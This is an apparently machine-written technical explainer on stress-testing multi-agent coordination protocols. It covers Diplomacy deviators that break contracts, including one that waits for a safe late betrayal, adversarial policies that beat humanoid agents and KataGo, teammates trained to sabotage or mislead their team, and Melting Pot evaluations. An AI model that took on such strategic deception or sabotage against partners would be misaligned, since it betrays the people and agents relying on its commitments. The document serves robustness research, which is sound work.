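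Before testing any deviators, Kramár and colleagues measured how much the protocols helped agents when nobody could break a contract. They placed k negotiating agents among 7 − k silent ones, for k from 1 to 6, and played 10,000 games for each setting. Both kinds used the same networks and method of choosing moves, so only the negotiation differed. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, because each had more partners to negotiate with.

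A ratio of 2.49 gives each negotiator only a small benefit. If each game counts as one win in total, seven identical agents would each win 14.3% of games. With six negotiators and a ratio of 2.49, each negotiator would win 15.6% and the silent agent 6.3%. The negotiators have little to gain because there is only one outsider to take wins from. Efficiency is not a useful measure here because the total number of wins stays the same however badly the players treat one another.

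### Breaking the contracts

Kramár and colleagues then removed the guarantee and added two scripted deviators. Both negotiate exactly as honest agents do and differ only when they move.

The Simple Deviator chooses its move as if it had signed no contract, and keeps the contract only by coincidence. It also ignores what the contract implies about its partner's next move. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then looks for the best action that keeps its own side and the best action among all its candidates. It breaks the contract if doing so has a higher estimated value.

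Even the Simple Deviator, which simply forgets its contracts, had a clear advantage over undefended negotiators, which keep every contract and never respond to a breach. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as these negotiators did. If it won three times as often, a lone deviator would win a third of all games instead of a seventh. A protocol that had looked valuable among honest agents thus gave an advantage to the first agent that ignored it.

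Two defences followed. A Binary Negotiator starts out honest and trusting. If a partner breaks a contract with it, it makes no more deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the offender lose. Where it would normally choose the action with the highest estimated chance of winning, V_i, it now maximises

V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the offender's chance of winning and α sets how much the punishment matters. With α at 0, the agent does not punish at all. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, which gives equal weight to the agent's own success and the offender's failure. Suppose one move would leave the sanctioner with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 18%, while another would leave them with 17% and 10%. The differences are 2 and 7 points, so the sanctioner takes the second move and gives up 3 points of its own to cost the offender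 8. With α at 0.25 it would have taken the first.

Neither defence hurts an agent's performance while everyone is honest, because both kinds of agent behave just like the undefended negotiators until somebody cheats them. The researchers again ran seven-player games with every mixture from one Conditional Deviator to six. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, though deviators could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when there were few of the latter. Sanctioning Agents did better, and whenever they outnumbered the deviators (up to three deviators), a deviator won much less often than a sanctioner.

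A test with one deviator would have missed this dependence on numbers. The defence relies on other players punishing the cheat and weakens as fewer of them are willing to do so, so any claim about it needs a limit on k.

The published ratios compare deviators with the honest players in the same games, so they have the same limitation as the rows of the table for the six agents. This is not a problem for a lone deviator. If all seven agents were honest, each would win a seventh of the time, so a ratio above 1 means the deviator gained by cheating. With three deviators, a tester who wants to know whether the third gained by cheating has to compare its win rate with that of an honest agent in games with two deviators.

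### A deviator that waits for its moment

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break a contract for even the slightest estimated advantage. This provokes retaliation early, which hurts them for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until breaking one looks both profitable and safe.

It relies on two quantities. The first, φ, is the immediate gain from cheating, the estimated value of its best available action minus the value of its best action within the contracts. The second, ψ, measures how much it has to fear from retaliation. The deviator takes the contract partner with the best chance of winning and calculates

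ψ = min(partner's chance, 1 − own chance − partner's chance).

The first term is small when even the strongest partner is weak, and the second when the other players have little chance of winning. In the second case, the partner already has good reason to fight the deviator, so a breach adds little hostility. If the deviator has a 60% chance of winning and its partner 30%, the other players share the remaining 10%, so ψ is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.1.

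The Learned Deviator has two thresholds, t_φ and t_ψ. It becomes a Conditional Deviator on the first turn when φ > t_φ and ψ < t_ψ, and remains one. The researchers chose the thresholds by grid search, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. To run this search, they halved the number of samples the agents used in their simulations. The deviator's structure is still hand-written and only the two thresholds are optimised, so it is a halfway step towards a trained adversary, whose whole policy can change.

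With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator won 1.7% more often than the sanctioners under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose, in relative terms. If win rates sum to one, a ratio of 1.017 raises the deviator's share of wins from 14.29% to about 14.49%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Over 40,000 games of simple wins and losses, the standard error of such a win rate is about 0.17 points, almost as large as the gain. Choosing the best thresholds from a grid also tends to make the result look better than it is. The experiment is good evidence that the remaining advantage is small, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

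The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. When it cheated, it did so late, on average on turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns, or turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won about 53% of the games in which it cheated. The thresholds make it wait until the players it might anger are weak, and by then it may well be winning anyway, so that figure doesn't mean that cheating raised its chances from 14% to 53%. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

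### Why the sanctioners are only nearly stable

Kramár and colleagues describe the sanctioning population as only near an equilibrium, for two reasons. First, a Sanctioning Agent could do slightly better by becoming a Learned Deviator. Second, punishing lowers the punisher's own chance of winning, as in the example where the sanctioner lost 3 points, so when others cheat, an agent may do better to leave the punishing to the rest.

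The temptations to cheat and to stop punishing cheaters can reinforce each other. If some agents cheat occasionally, those who punish them regularly lose some of their own payoff. If they then stop punishing, cheating becomes more profitable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable. Bachrach and Kramár expect that learning agents might gradually become less cooperative, and suggest that repeated games with the same opponents, or a reputation system, may be necessary to prevent this.

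The main experiments could not show such a decline, because the networks and the sanctioners' rules stayed fixed. Another limitation is that the value network comes from agents that never negotiated, so its estimate of a position presumably leaves out the retaliation that a breach will provoke. That would help explain why the Conditional Deviator cheats so readily. An agent that learned moving and negotiating jointly might cheat less, or do so more effectively.

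Learning agents can also respond to sanctions by promising less, as in the climate simulation, where countries trained under the penalties they faced. Each year they offered one another commitments to cut methane, accepted or rejected them, and then acted. Without a penalty for breaking a commitment, the group's total score ranged from −89.50 to −88.15 over three training runs, worse than the −87.12 of the fixed plan of equal effort. A low penalty raised the score to between −85.86 and −85.10, although the countries still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. Under a medium penalty, they broke none and scored about as well.

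A high penalty ended the violations too, but the group's score fell to between −88.53 and −85.71. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries accepted average commitments of at most 0.32, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium penalty. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present this as a proof of concept with four identical countries, so the results are not evidence about real treaties. Still, a tester who counted only broken promises would have rated the medium and high penalties equally. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the Learned Deviator negotiated by the same fixed procedure as everyone else, so the 99.8% measures honesty among agents that could not choose to promise less.

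Both sides of a one-turn contract act at the same moment, which rules out another kind of cheating, where a player accepts help now in return for help later and then fails to deliver. In many real agreements one side performs first, for example when a buyer pays before the seller ships. With a contract over several turns, players would also have to decide whether a late partner had broken it or only fallen behind. In the Diplomacy experiments every violation was unmistakable, and a defender that responded to one never forgave it. The tests do not show how such a defender would treat a partner that broke a contract by accident.

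All three deviators also chose their offers as an honest agent would and cheated, if at all, only when they moved. None of the scripts included an attack that Propose-Choose makes possible. Under that protocol, a contract fixes every move a partner will make, so a deviator could offer one in order to leave the partner's supply centres undefended.

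## Training an adversary against the protocol

To look for attacks that nobody has thought to script, a tester can train a new agent against the protocol's followers, rewarding it for profit or damage. Training can change this agent's whole policy, whereas in the Learned Deviator it changes only two thresholds.

### Turning the other agents into an environment

The tester first freezes the compliant agents, so that they don't learn from one repetition of the task to the next. They still react to events, and may remember and punish a violation. A new agent with a randomly initialised network then takes one of the places in the group. It can take the same actions as any other participant, and it trains by reinforcement learning over many repetitions.

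Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this as a learning problem for a single agent. The frozen agents follow a fixed policy σ, so their choices are simply part of how the environment responds. If the adversary takes action a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ is

P_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where b runs over everything the frozen agents might jointly do. The adversary searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the frozen agents have memories, s has to include what they remember, and the adversary will often need a memory of its own to keep track.

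Suppose the adversary is one of the six agents that share a resource for 60 steps, and each compliant agent gives up its turns after its first collision. The adversary isn't given this rule and at first claims steps at random. The first time it claims a particular agent's step, the two collide and it earns nothing, but it earns one unit each time it claims one of that agent's later steps. Training makes these claims more likely until the adversary claims every step and earns 55 units instead of 10.

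Gleave and colleagues argue that the frozen opponents are realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. The test is less informative for agents that keep learning after release. These agents might learn to resist the attack, or an adversary might exploit their learning.

### Choosing what to reward

In a two-player contest such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so rewarding the adversary for winning also rewards it for harming its opponent. Participants in a coordination protocol usually share some interests, so the tester has to decide what to reward the adversary for.

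Rewarding it with its own payoff, u_i, models a selfish participant, and rewarding it with the negative of everyone else's total payoff models a saboteur. A mixture,

r = u_i − β Σ_{j≠i} u_j,

models a rival that benefits when the others do badly. With β = 0.5, it will give up as much as half a unit of its own to destroy one unit of theirs.

The choice of reward can determine whether the test finds a problem. When the compliant agents never yield after a collision, an adversary collects 10 units whether it follows the protocol or claims every step. An adversary trained on its own payoff may therefore well settle on complying, and the tester would see no problem. Yet if it claims every step, the other five agents lose all 50 of their units. Switching from complying to claiming every step would raise a saboteur's reward from −50 to 0, and would raise even a mixture with β = 0.1 from 5 to 10.

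The reward should also match the promise under test. If every compliant agent is supposed to receive at least 8 of its 10 units, an adversary that takes 1 unit from each of the five does not break the promise, but one that takes 2.5 units from a single agent does. The saboteur's reward is higher for the first adversary, because it does twice as much total damage. To test the promise, the tester would reward the adversary for lowering the smallest payoff among the compliant agents.

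Real attackers may not know what rewards the other agents receive. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead listed ways a group can fail at its task, such as taking damage or running out of time, and weighted them by hand. They then trained a network to estimate the adversary's reward at each step from the adversary's limited observations. A tester who runs the simulation can read the other agents' rewards directly, but may still want intermediate rewards like these, because an agent learns slowly if its only signal comes at the end of a long game.

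### Access, budget and repeated runs

Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary black-box access, meaning it could play against its victim as often as it needed and observe the victim's actions, but not the numbers inside its network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their adversary more access when they attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies. Its win rate depended heavily on how accurate those predictions were. Against a version of KataGo that examined eight positions before each move, one adversary won 88% of games when it simulated this look-ahead, but 15% when it assumed there was none.

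An adversary that simulates an outside attacker should have only the access that the threat model allows. But the protocol's developer has good reason to use everything available, including the weights, to estimate the worst case.

The tester should also report how much training the adversary needed, because an attacker with unlimited resources could train a stronger player. Each adversary in the study by Gleave and colleagues trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used for the victims. Wang and colleagues likewise report the adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's. They also look for a circular pattern, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and that player beats the adversary. This suggests the adversary has found a specific weakness and is not just better at the game.

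Training results depend on chance, so one run is not enough. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries with different random seeds against each victim and used the best of them in their final comparisons. The best run is the right one for a worst-case claim, but the tester should score it again on fresh games, because the highest of five noisy scores is partly luck. Five runs can also miss a weakness. If each run independently has a 20% chance of finding it, all five will miss it with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

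The compliant agents also need to be trained with several seeds, because an attack may exploit a quirk in one trained network even if the protocol is sound. If the same attack succeeds against compliant agents from separate training runs, the fault is more likely in the rules or in how the agents learned them.

If the threat model allows collusion, the tester trains several adversaries as a team. k-resilience requires that no coalition member can profit from deviating, even at the expense of the others. To test for this, the tester would reward the whole team for a single member's payoff rather than for their combined payoff.

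*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trained one to four adversaries that saw only part of their surroundings. The adversaries were prey in a simulated chase, and their victims were two or three predators. Each prey learned a separate policy for each number of predators it might see, and these policies shared some training data because some situations were rare. On average, the predators performed at 52% to 59% of their level against prey that followed a simple movement script, depending on what limited the prey's view.

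Some of that drop reflects ordinary skill, since the trained prey used their greater speed to reach the edge of the map and dodge. The adversaries also did better than prey trained by self-play in at least 94% of the settings, which is a more informative comparison. Peng and colleagues tried one, two and three adversaries in StarCraft II battles and found that larger groups were generally more effective.

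### Humanoids that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated two-legged robots that had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

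To find out how the adversary won, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. This raised the normal blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, however, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, and it barely obstructed the runner physically.

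The same check would help test a coordination protocol. If compliant agents do better when they cannot see the adversary, their own reactions are causing the damage, and changing those reactions might be enough to prevent it. If hiding the adversary makes no difference, it is probably taking or blocking something they need.

Gleave and colleagues also tried a blocker that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not defeat the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, however, these untrained opponents sometimes won 30% to 50% of games. Without these baselines, an adversary's win rate in that game would look much more impressive.

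The attack did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. All three victims had learned the game in the same way, with different random seeds.

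Adversaries did much worse still when the wrestlers were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is limited by having fewer joint positions to vary, with 15 for the four-legged body and 24 for the humanoid. The two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

Peng and colleagues describe two 2021 extensions of this work. Xian Wu and colleagues directed the adversary at the part of the victim's observations that the victim was most sensitive to. Wenbo Guo and colleagues extended the method to games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and rewarded the adversary with its own gain minus the victim's.

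### The attack on KataGo

The humanoids were not especially skilled, and stronger players might be harder to exploit. KataGo was a demanding test of that idea. It learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Without look-ahead it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with enough look-ahead it is far better than any human.

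Wang and colleagues started their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an untrained adversary that played only the finished version would lose every game and have little to learn from. They moved it to stronger versions whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They trained it only on its own moves because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary created positions in which KataGo passed too early, then passed as well and won on points under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with.

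Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers repeated the whole procedure against the patched program with more compute, using 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training used. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

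This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original version examining ten million positions per move. The standard error for so few games is about 6 percentage points, but even a much lower win rate would be remarkable against such an opponent. More look-ahead made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

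The researchers also wrote several attacks by hand, but none worked well against the patched program. Others in the computer Go community have since confirmed the ring attack, and versions of it have beaten several other leading programs. KataGo's developers began training it on such positions, but Wang and colleagues then retrained their adversary and started winning again.

### When one member of a team turns

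A deviator inside a coordination protocol takes the place of a cooperating agent, whereas the adversary in Go and the humanoid games is openly an opponent. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) studied such a deviator in StarCraft II in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Five units had trained together to win battles against an equal force controlled by the game, and the attacker could interfere with what one of the five observed.

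Their attack has two steps. The first trains a policy to pick the most damaging action for the compromised unit at each moment, again with its teammates frozen. The second alters the unit's observations so that its own network chooses that action, which requires access to the network's weights. To evaluate the first step alone, Lin and colleagues took direct control of the unit and played 500 games with each way of choosing its actions.

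| How the compromised unit acted | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Chose the action its own network rated lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Followed a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall in the win rate to 0% (from a starting value that it gives as 98.9%). But random actions alone had already brought the rate down to 3.4%. They also caused most of the loss in reward:

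(20.00 − 11.10) / (20.00 − 9.39) = 0.84.

Training the adversary therefore added only about a sixth of the damage, and the rest came from having one teammate that was no longer useful.

The trained policy's behaviour fits this reading. The unit left its team at the start and hid until the others were almost beaten, then approached the enemy and usually died. It only occasionally lured a teammate away. Lin and colleagues did not test a unit that stood still, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the adversary's absence.

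### Steering teammates into failure

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains an adversary to mislead its teammates rather than merely abandon them. The adversary cannot alter any agent's observations or read its teammates' networks. It can see the full state of the game during training, but only its own observations afterwards.

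They gave the adversary an extra reward for influence. A natural measure is mutual information, which is high when knowing the adversary's action a makes a teammate's next action b easier to predict:

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a).

Here H stands for uncertainty, and both terms are conditional on the current situation. The adversary can raise this quantity without influencing anybody by matching its own actions to what its teammates were going to do anyway, which lowers H(b | a). Li and colleagues therefore dropped that term and kept H(b), which rewards the adversary for making its teammates' behaviour less predictable.

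Unpredictable teammates may still do well, so they went a step further. A second learning agent proposes a target action for each teammate, chosen so that the group as a whole fails, and the adversary earns more when a separate network predicts that its teammates will move towards their targets. The full reward is

r_total = r_harm + λ · influence,

where λ sets the weight of the influence term. The second agent takes part only in training.

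Li and colleagues compared this method with four other attacks, using five seeds for each, and it did the most damage in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one StarCraft battle, the adversary's teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over many targets. On a simulated running robot, restoring the term Li and colleagues had dropped made the attack weaker than the plain method of Gleave and colleagues.

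They also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the remaining robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot left the group to join the adversary. Because the others had still gathered when a teammate merely drove away, this is fairly direct evidence that the adversary influenced the robot that joined it, though there were only ten trials of each method.

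The evidence from StarCraft is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues object that Li and colleagues did not show whether the team failed because the adversary influenced it or because it had lost an ally. In Peng and colleagues' own experiments, making one team member act at random was enough to increase failures severely, much as Lin and colleagues had found.

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the team intact. Their adversaries are bystanders that belong to neither side and never attack anyone. In a battle between two groups of eight soldiers, training the bystanders reduced the victims' win rate from 95% to 8%. The victims had trained among bystanders that moved at random, so extra units were familiar to them too.

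### Comparing with a random and an inactive agent

Most agents that deviate from a coordination protocol occupy a member's place, so the tester needs to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of losing a contributor. This requires two additional control runs, one that replaces the adversary with an agent that does nothing and one that replaces it with an agent that acts at random. If there are several adversaries, each control run needs to replace all of them.

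Suppose that, of the six agents sharing a resource, the compliant ones never yield. An inactive agent leaves its own 10 steps unused, so efficiency falls from 100% to 83%, but each of the others still collects 10 units. An agent that claims each step with probability one half collides with the others on an average of 25 of their 50 steps, so they lose 25 units and efficiency falls to 50%. An adversary that claims every step makes them lose all 50 units. Random behaviour therefore accounts for half of the adversary's harm to the others, and inactivity accounts for none of it.

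The proportions were very different in the StarCraft battle because the units depended on each other's fighting strength. A team that needs every member can look extremely vulnerable to a trained adversary when its real problem is a lack of spare capacity. Such a team would gain little from better detection of cheats but might gain a lot from an extra member.

An inactive agent can be an obstacle, for example if it stands in a doorway. If that seems likely, the tester can also remove the agent and see how the smaller group does.

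### A lower bound on the worst case

Write G(τ) for the deviation gain of a policy τ against the frozen agents. The best response is the policy with the largest gain, and training produces some policy τ̂ that may fall well short of it:

G(τ̂) ≤ max_τ G(τ).

If a protocol is supposed to guarantee that no deviator gains more than ε, finding G(τ̂) > ε refutes the guarantee, but finding G(τ̂) ≤ ε is only weak evidence for it, because a better adversary might exist. The same holds for guarantees that limit harm.

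Suppose an adversary trained against the agents that give up after one collision learns only to drive out one neighbour. It wastes one unit in the collision and then takes the neighbour's other nine, for a gain of 9. From this result, a tester would rightly reject a promise that nobody gains more than 5, but might wrongly accept a promise that nobody gains more than 10, since the best response gains 45.

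Such failures happen in practice. In the battle between groups of eight soldiers, Peng and colleagues trained some adversaries with their own estimated reward, which reduced the victims' win rate by 80%, and others with an earlier type of reward, which reduced it by only 20%. A test using only the earlier reward would have made the team look fairly robust. With two adversaries, training also took 18 million games with the earlier reward, compared with 2 million with the estimated one.

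A tester can make a failed attack more informative by running the same training procedure on a protocol with a known flaw. The rule of giving up after one collision works for this because the best response to it is worth 55 units. If the adversary reaches 50 or more against that rule but gains nothing against the protocol under test, the failure is some evidence of robustness. If it never gets beyond 19 against the flawed rule, the search is too weak to support a conclusion. Trying several rewards and training methods and keeping the worst result for the protocol also helps, because no single attack was the strongest in all of Li and colleagues' tasks.

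A successful attack does not always reveal a design mistake. Gleave and colleagues studied only games with a winner and a loser, partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in cooperative activities such as driving. An attack's result is therefore easier to judge when another protocol is tested against an adversary with the same budget.

### The objection that trained adversaries are too narrow

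The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to amateur players, and the blocker that made the runner fall could not stand. It is reasonable to doubt that testing against such opponents shows much about real use, because few co-players will behave this way by accident or have the chance to practise against frozen copies for millions of steps.

Ma and colleagues accept that adversarial policies are narrow, and explain that the adversary gives up general ability to exploit one victim more thoroughly. They also describe how an attacker could practise against a victim. If a manufacturer sells many identical robots whose policies stay fixed for months between updates, an attack developed by practising against one robot works on all the others.

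The main argument for these adversaries is that they reveal faults that ordinary opponents miss. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A person can also learn the attack on the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

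The expert's success also shows that an adversary's own results can understate how widespread a fault is. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, partly because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would make. The human expert, who understood the idea behind the attack, beat Leela Zero as well.

Other attacks are specific to one network. When Wang and colleagues tested successive versions of their adversary on KataGo networks from different stages of training, the versions that beat the final network often failed against a much earlier one, and vice versa. The next update may remove such a fault, but the updated network may have a different one.

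To tell the two cases apart, a tester can watch what the adversary does, describe it in words and write it as a script. If the script also defeats compliant agents from other training runs, people or other programs could exploit the weakness without any training of their own. The tester can then add the script to the scripted deviators used to test every later version of the protocol.

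## Testing with populations never seen in training

Most unfamiliar co-players a protocol's followers meet will not have practised exploiting them. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games first released in 2021, tests how trained agents cope with such co-players.

### A familiar game with unfamiliar players

Leibo and colleagues build each test from two parts. The substrate is the physical side of a game, including the map, the objects and the rules for what happens when agents act. The background population consists of other agents, called bots, which the testers train separately. Combining the two gives a scenario:

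substrate + background population = scenario.

The agents under test are called the focal population. Their developers may train them on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agents don't train during it, though they can remember and react to events within a game. Because they already know the map and objects, a drop in their score most likely reflects trouble with the other players.

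The 2021 release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players. Leibo and colleagues designed it to compare training methods, but a tester can also use it to evaluate a written protocol by filling the focal population with agents that follow the protocol. They left out games about communication, so testing a protocol that relies on announcements would require a new substrate with a message channel, and bots that ignore the announcements or attach other meanings to them.

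The main measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the average total reward of the focal agents:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) Σ_i c_i E[R_i].

M is the substrate, and m is the number of focal agents. The tester draws the focal agents from the population f and the bots from g. R_i is the reward collected in seat i over a whole game. The number c_i is 1 if a focal agent occupies seat i and 0 if a bot does, so the bots' rewards do not count. E is the average over the draws of agents and bots and over chance events in the game.

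Take again the six agents that share a resource for 60 steps, each claiming its own step in every round of six and never yielding. Suppose two bots come from a group that uses the same roster backwards, so the agent in seat 1 claims step 6, the agent in seat 2 claims step 5, and so on. If the bots sit in seats 1 and 2, they collide with the focal agents in seats 6 and 5, and nobody claims steps 1 and 2. The focal agents in seats 3 and 4 collect 10 units each and the other two collect nothing:

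R̄ = (10 + 10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 5.

If the bots sat in seats 1 and 6, they would just swap steps with each other, and everyone would collect 10. The focal agents collect an average of 6 across all the ways of seating two bots. No player in this example is hostile or breaks the rules it learned.

### Residents, visitors and copies

Leibo and colleagues compare the tester to a self-driving car company, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, after a few years of success, the majority. Melting Pot therefore varies the proportion of focal agents.

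In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether cooperation among a protocol's followers survives a few outsiders who do not share it. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and a follower has to recognise their convention and adapt to it. With two focal agents among four bots that use the reversed roster, the focal average falls from 6 to 2. A visitor that noticed the collisions in the first round and switched to the bots' order would lose only one unit, but the protocol has no rule for switching.

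One of the original visitor scenarios uses Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which sixteen players plant berries, and each colour ripens faster the more of it there is. Four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that persistently plant green. If the focal agents keep planting red, everybody harvests less, so they do best by planting green too. A protocol of always planting red would fail here, however well it worked when every player followed it.

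In universalization mode, the tester fills every seat with copies of one focal policy and uses no bots, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. The six roster-followers pass easily, with 10 units each. Teams that have divided up the work can fail badly. In a game where players keep two chains of chemical reactions going, one population averaged 237.9 in training and between 139 and 178 in the scenarios with bots, but 1.5 when a single policy filled every seat. Some of its members had learned specialised jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

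A developer could easily include this mode in training because it needs no outsiders, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures rather than to test generalisation. It also shows whether a protocol's division of work relies on particular agents. Copies of one agent can still fill every job if the rules assign jobs at the start of each game, but when the jobs exist only as habits of particular agents, the group depends on having the right members present.

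### Making and checking the bots

A bot's designer first describes the behaviour they want and can then reward the bot for it. The simulation records events such as one player cleaning a stretch of river, so the designer can reward a bot for cleaning even though the game does not. When the behaviour has to depend on circumstances, Leibo and colleagues train one network to perform several simple behaviours on command and write a short script that switches between them. They used this method to make a bot that cleans only while other players are cleaning.

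Trust was harder, because nobody knew how to train agents to trust each other. In one version of Commons Harvest, a game about picking apples without exhausting the trees, two agents have to guard the two entrances to a room and leave enough apples for the patch to regrow. The designers penalised their bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard one entrance and pick apples only on its own side, which made it a dependable partner for any agent that could rely on it.

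The bots also have to behave as intended around unfamiliar agents, because they never encountered the focal agents in training. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained the bots alongside others that were likely to resemble the focal agents. They then watched each candidate bot play 10 to 30 games with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected those that did not do what their training had rewarded.

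This check is fairly weak, since a bot that misbehaves in 5% of games has a probability of 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 of behaving correctly in all 30. A tester should also log what the bots do in the real test, because a supposed free rider that sometimes cleans the river makes the focal agents look better than they are.

### Clean Up, from training to test

In the game Clean Up, seven players live beside an orchard and a river. Each apple is worth 1 point to the player who picks it. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and the apples stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 of the game's 1,000 steps.

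Leibo and colleagues trained agents on this substrate for a billion steps with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. They used each algorithm twice, first rewarding each agent for its own apples and then rewarding every agent with the group's average. The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent for V-MPO, the algorithm whose group-reward agents did best in training.

| Situation | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
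|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four residents, three free-riding bots | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Three visitors, four altruistic bots | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Three visitors, four turn-taking bots that clean first | 137.7 | 185.1 |
| Three visitors, four turn-taking bots that eat first | 93.9 | 159.3 |
| Six residents, one bot that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Seven copies of one policy | 0.9 | 13.5 |

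The agents trained on their own reward never got the orchard growing by themselves, but they collected 280.5 apples each when placed with four altruists, which cleaned the river and rarely ate. Living off the altruists was the intended solution to that scenario, so a high score there is weak evidence of how a population would manage alone.

The group-reward agents' cooperation was fragile. With three free riders present, their average score fell by 85%, from 188.6 to 28.4. Seven players had also shared the apples in training, so sharing cannot fully explain the drop. The score of 13.5 for seven copies suggests that the agents had divided the labour, with some mostly cleaning and others mostly picking.

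Melting Pot draws each focal agent independently, which exposes a population's dependence on particular members. If two of the seven trained agents did all the cleaning, four independent draws would miss both with probability (5/7)⁴ ≈ 0.26, leaving nobody to clean. The free-rider scenario therefore tests both the residents' tolerance of free riders and their dependence on particular members. A tester can separate the two by running four residents with three more focal agents drawn in the same way, and then replacing those three with the bots.

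All these figures come from one training run for each version of the algorithm. Another run might have produced a different division of labour, or none.

### Group rewards and robustness

Across all the games, agents trained on group reward did worse in the test scenarios than agents trained on their own reward, although they scored highest in every row of the Clean Up table. This was the most surprising result of the 2021 study, and it was not limited to the stag hunt.

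In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, eight players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting and then challenge one another. With A3C, another of the three algorithms, group-reward agents averaged 20.0 in training and self-interested agents 7.1. When a single agent of either kind joined seven bots that cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, the order reversed, with the group-reward agent averaging 8.7 and the self-interested agent 52.3.

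In the open version of Commons Harvest, which has sixteen players, the advantage of group reward shrank as bots replaced trained agents. In training with V-MPO, the group-reward agents collected 65.7 apples each and the self-interested ones 16.3. When two greedy, aggressive bots replaced two of the agents, the averages were 24.5 and 16.2. With six such bots, they were 13.4 and 15.9, which put the self-interested agents slightly ahead. The self-interested agents' score hardly changed, presumably because they stripped the trees whoever else was playing.

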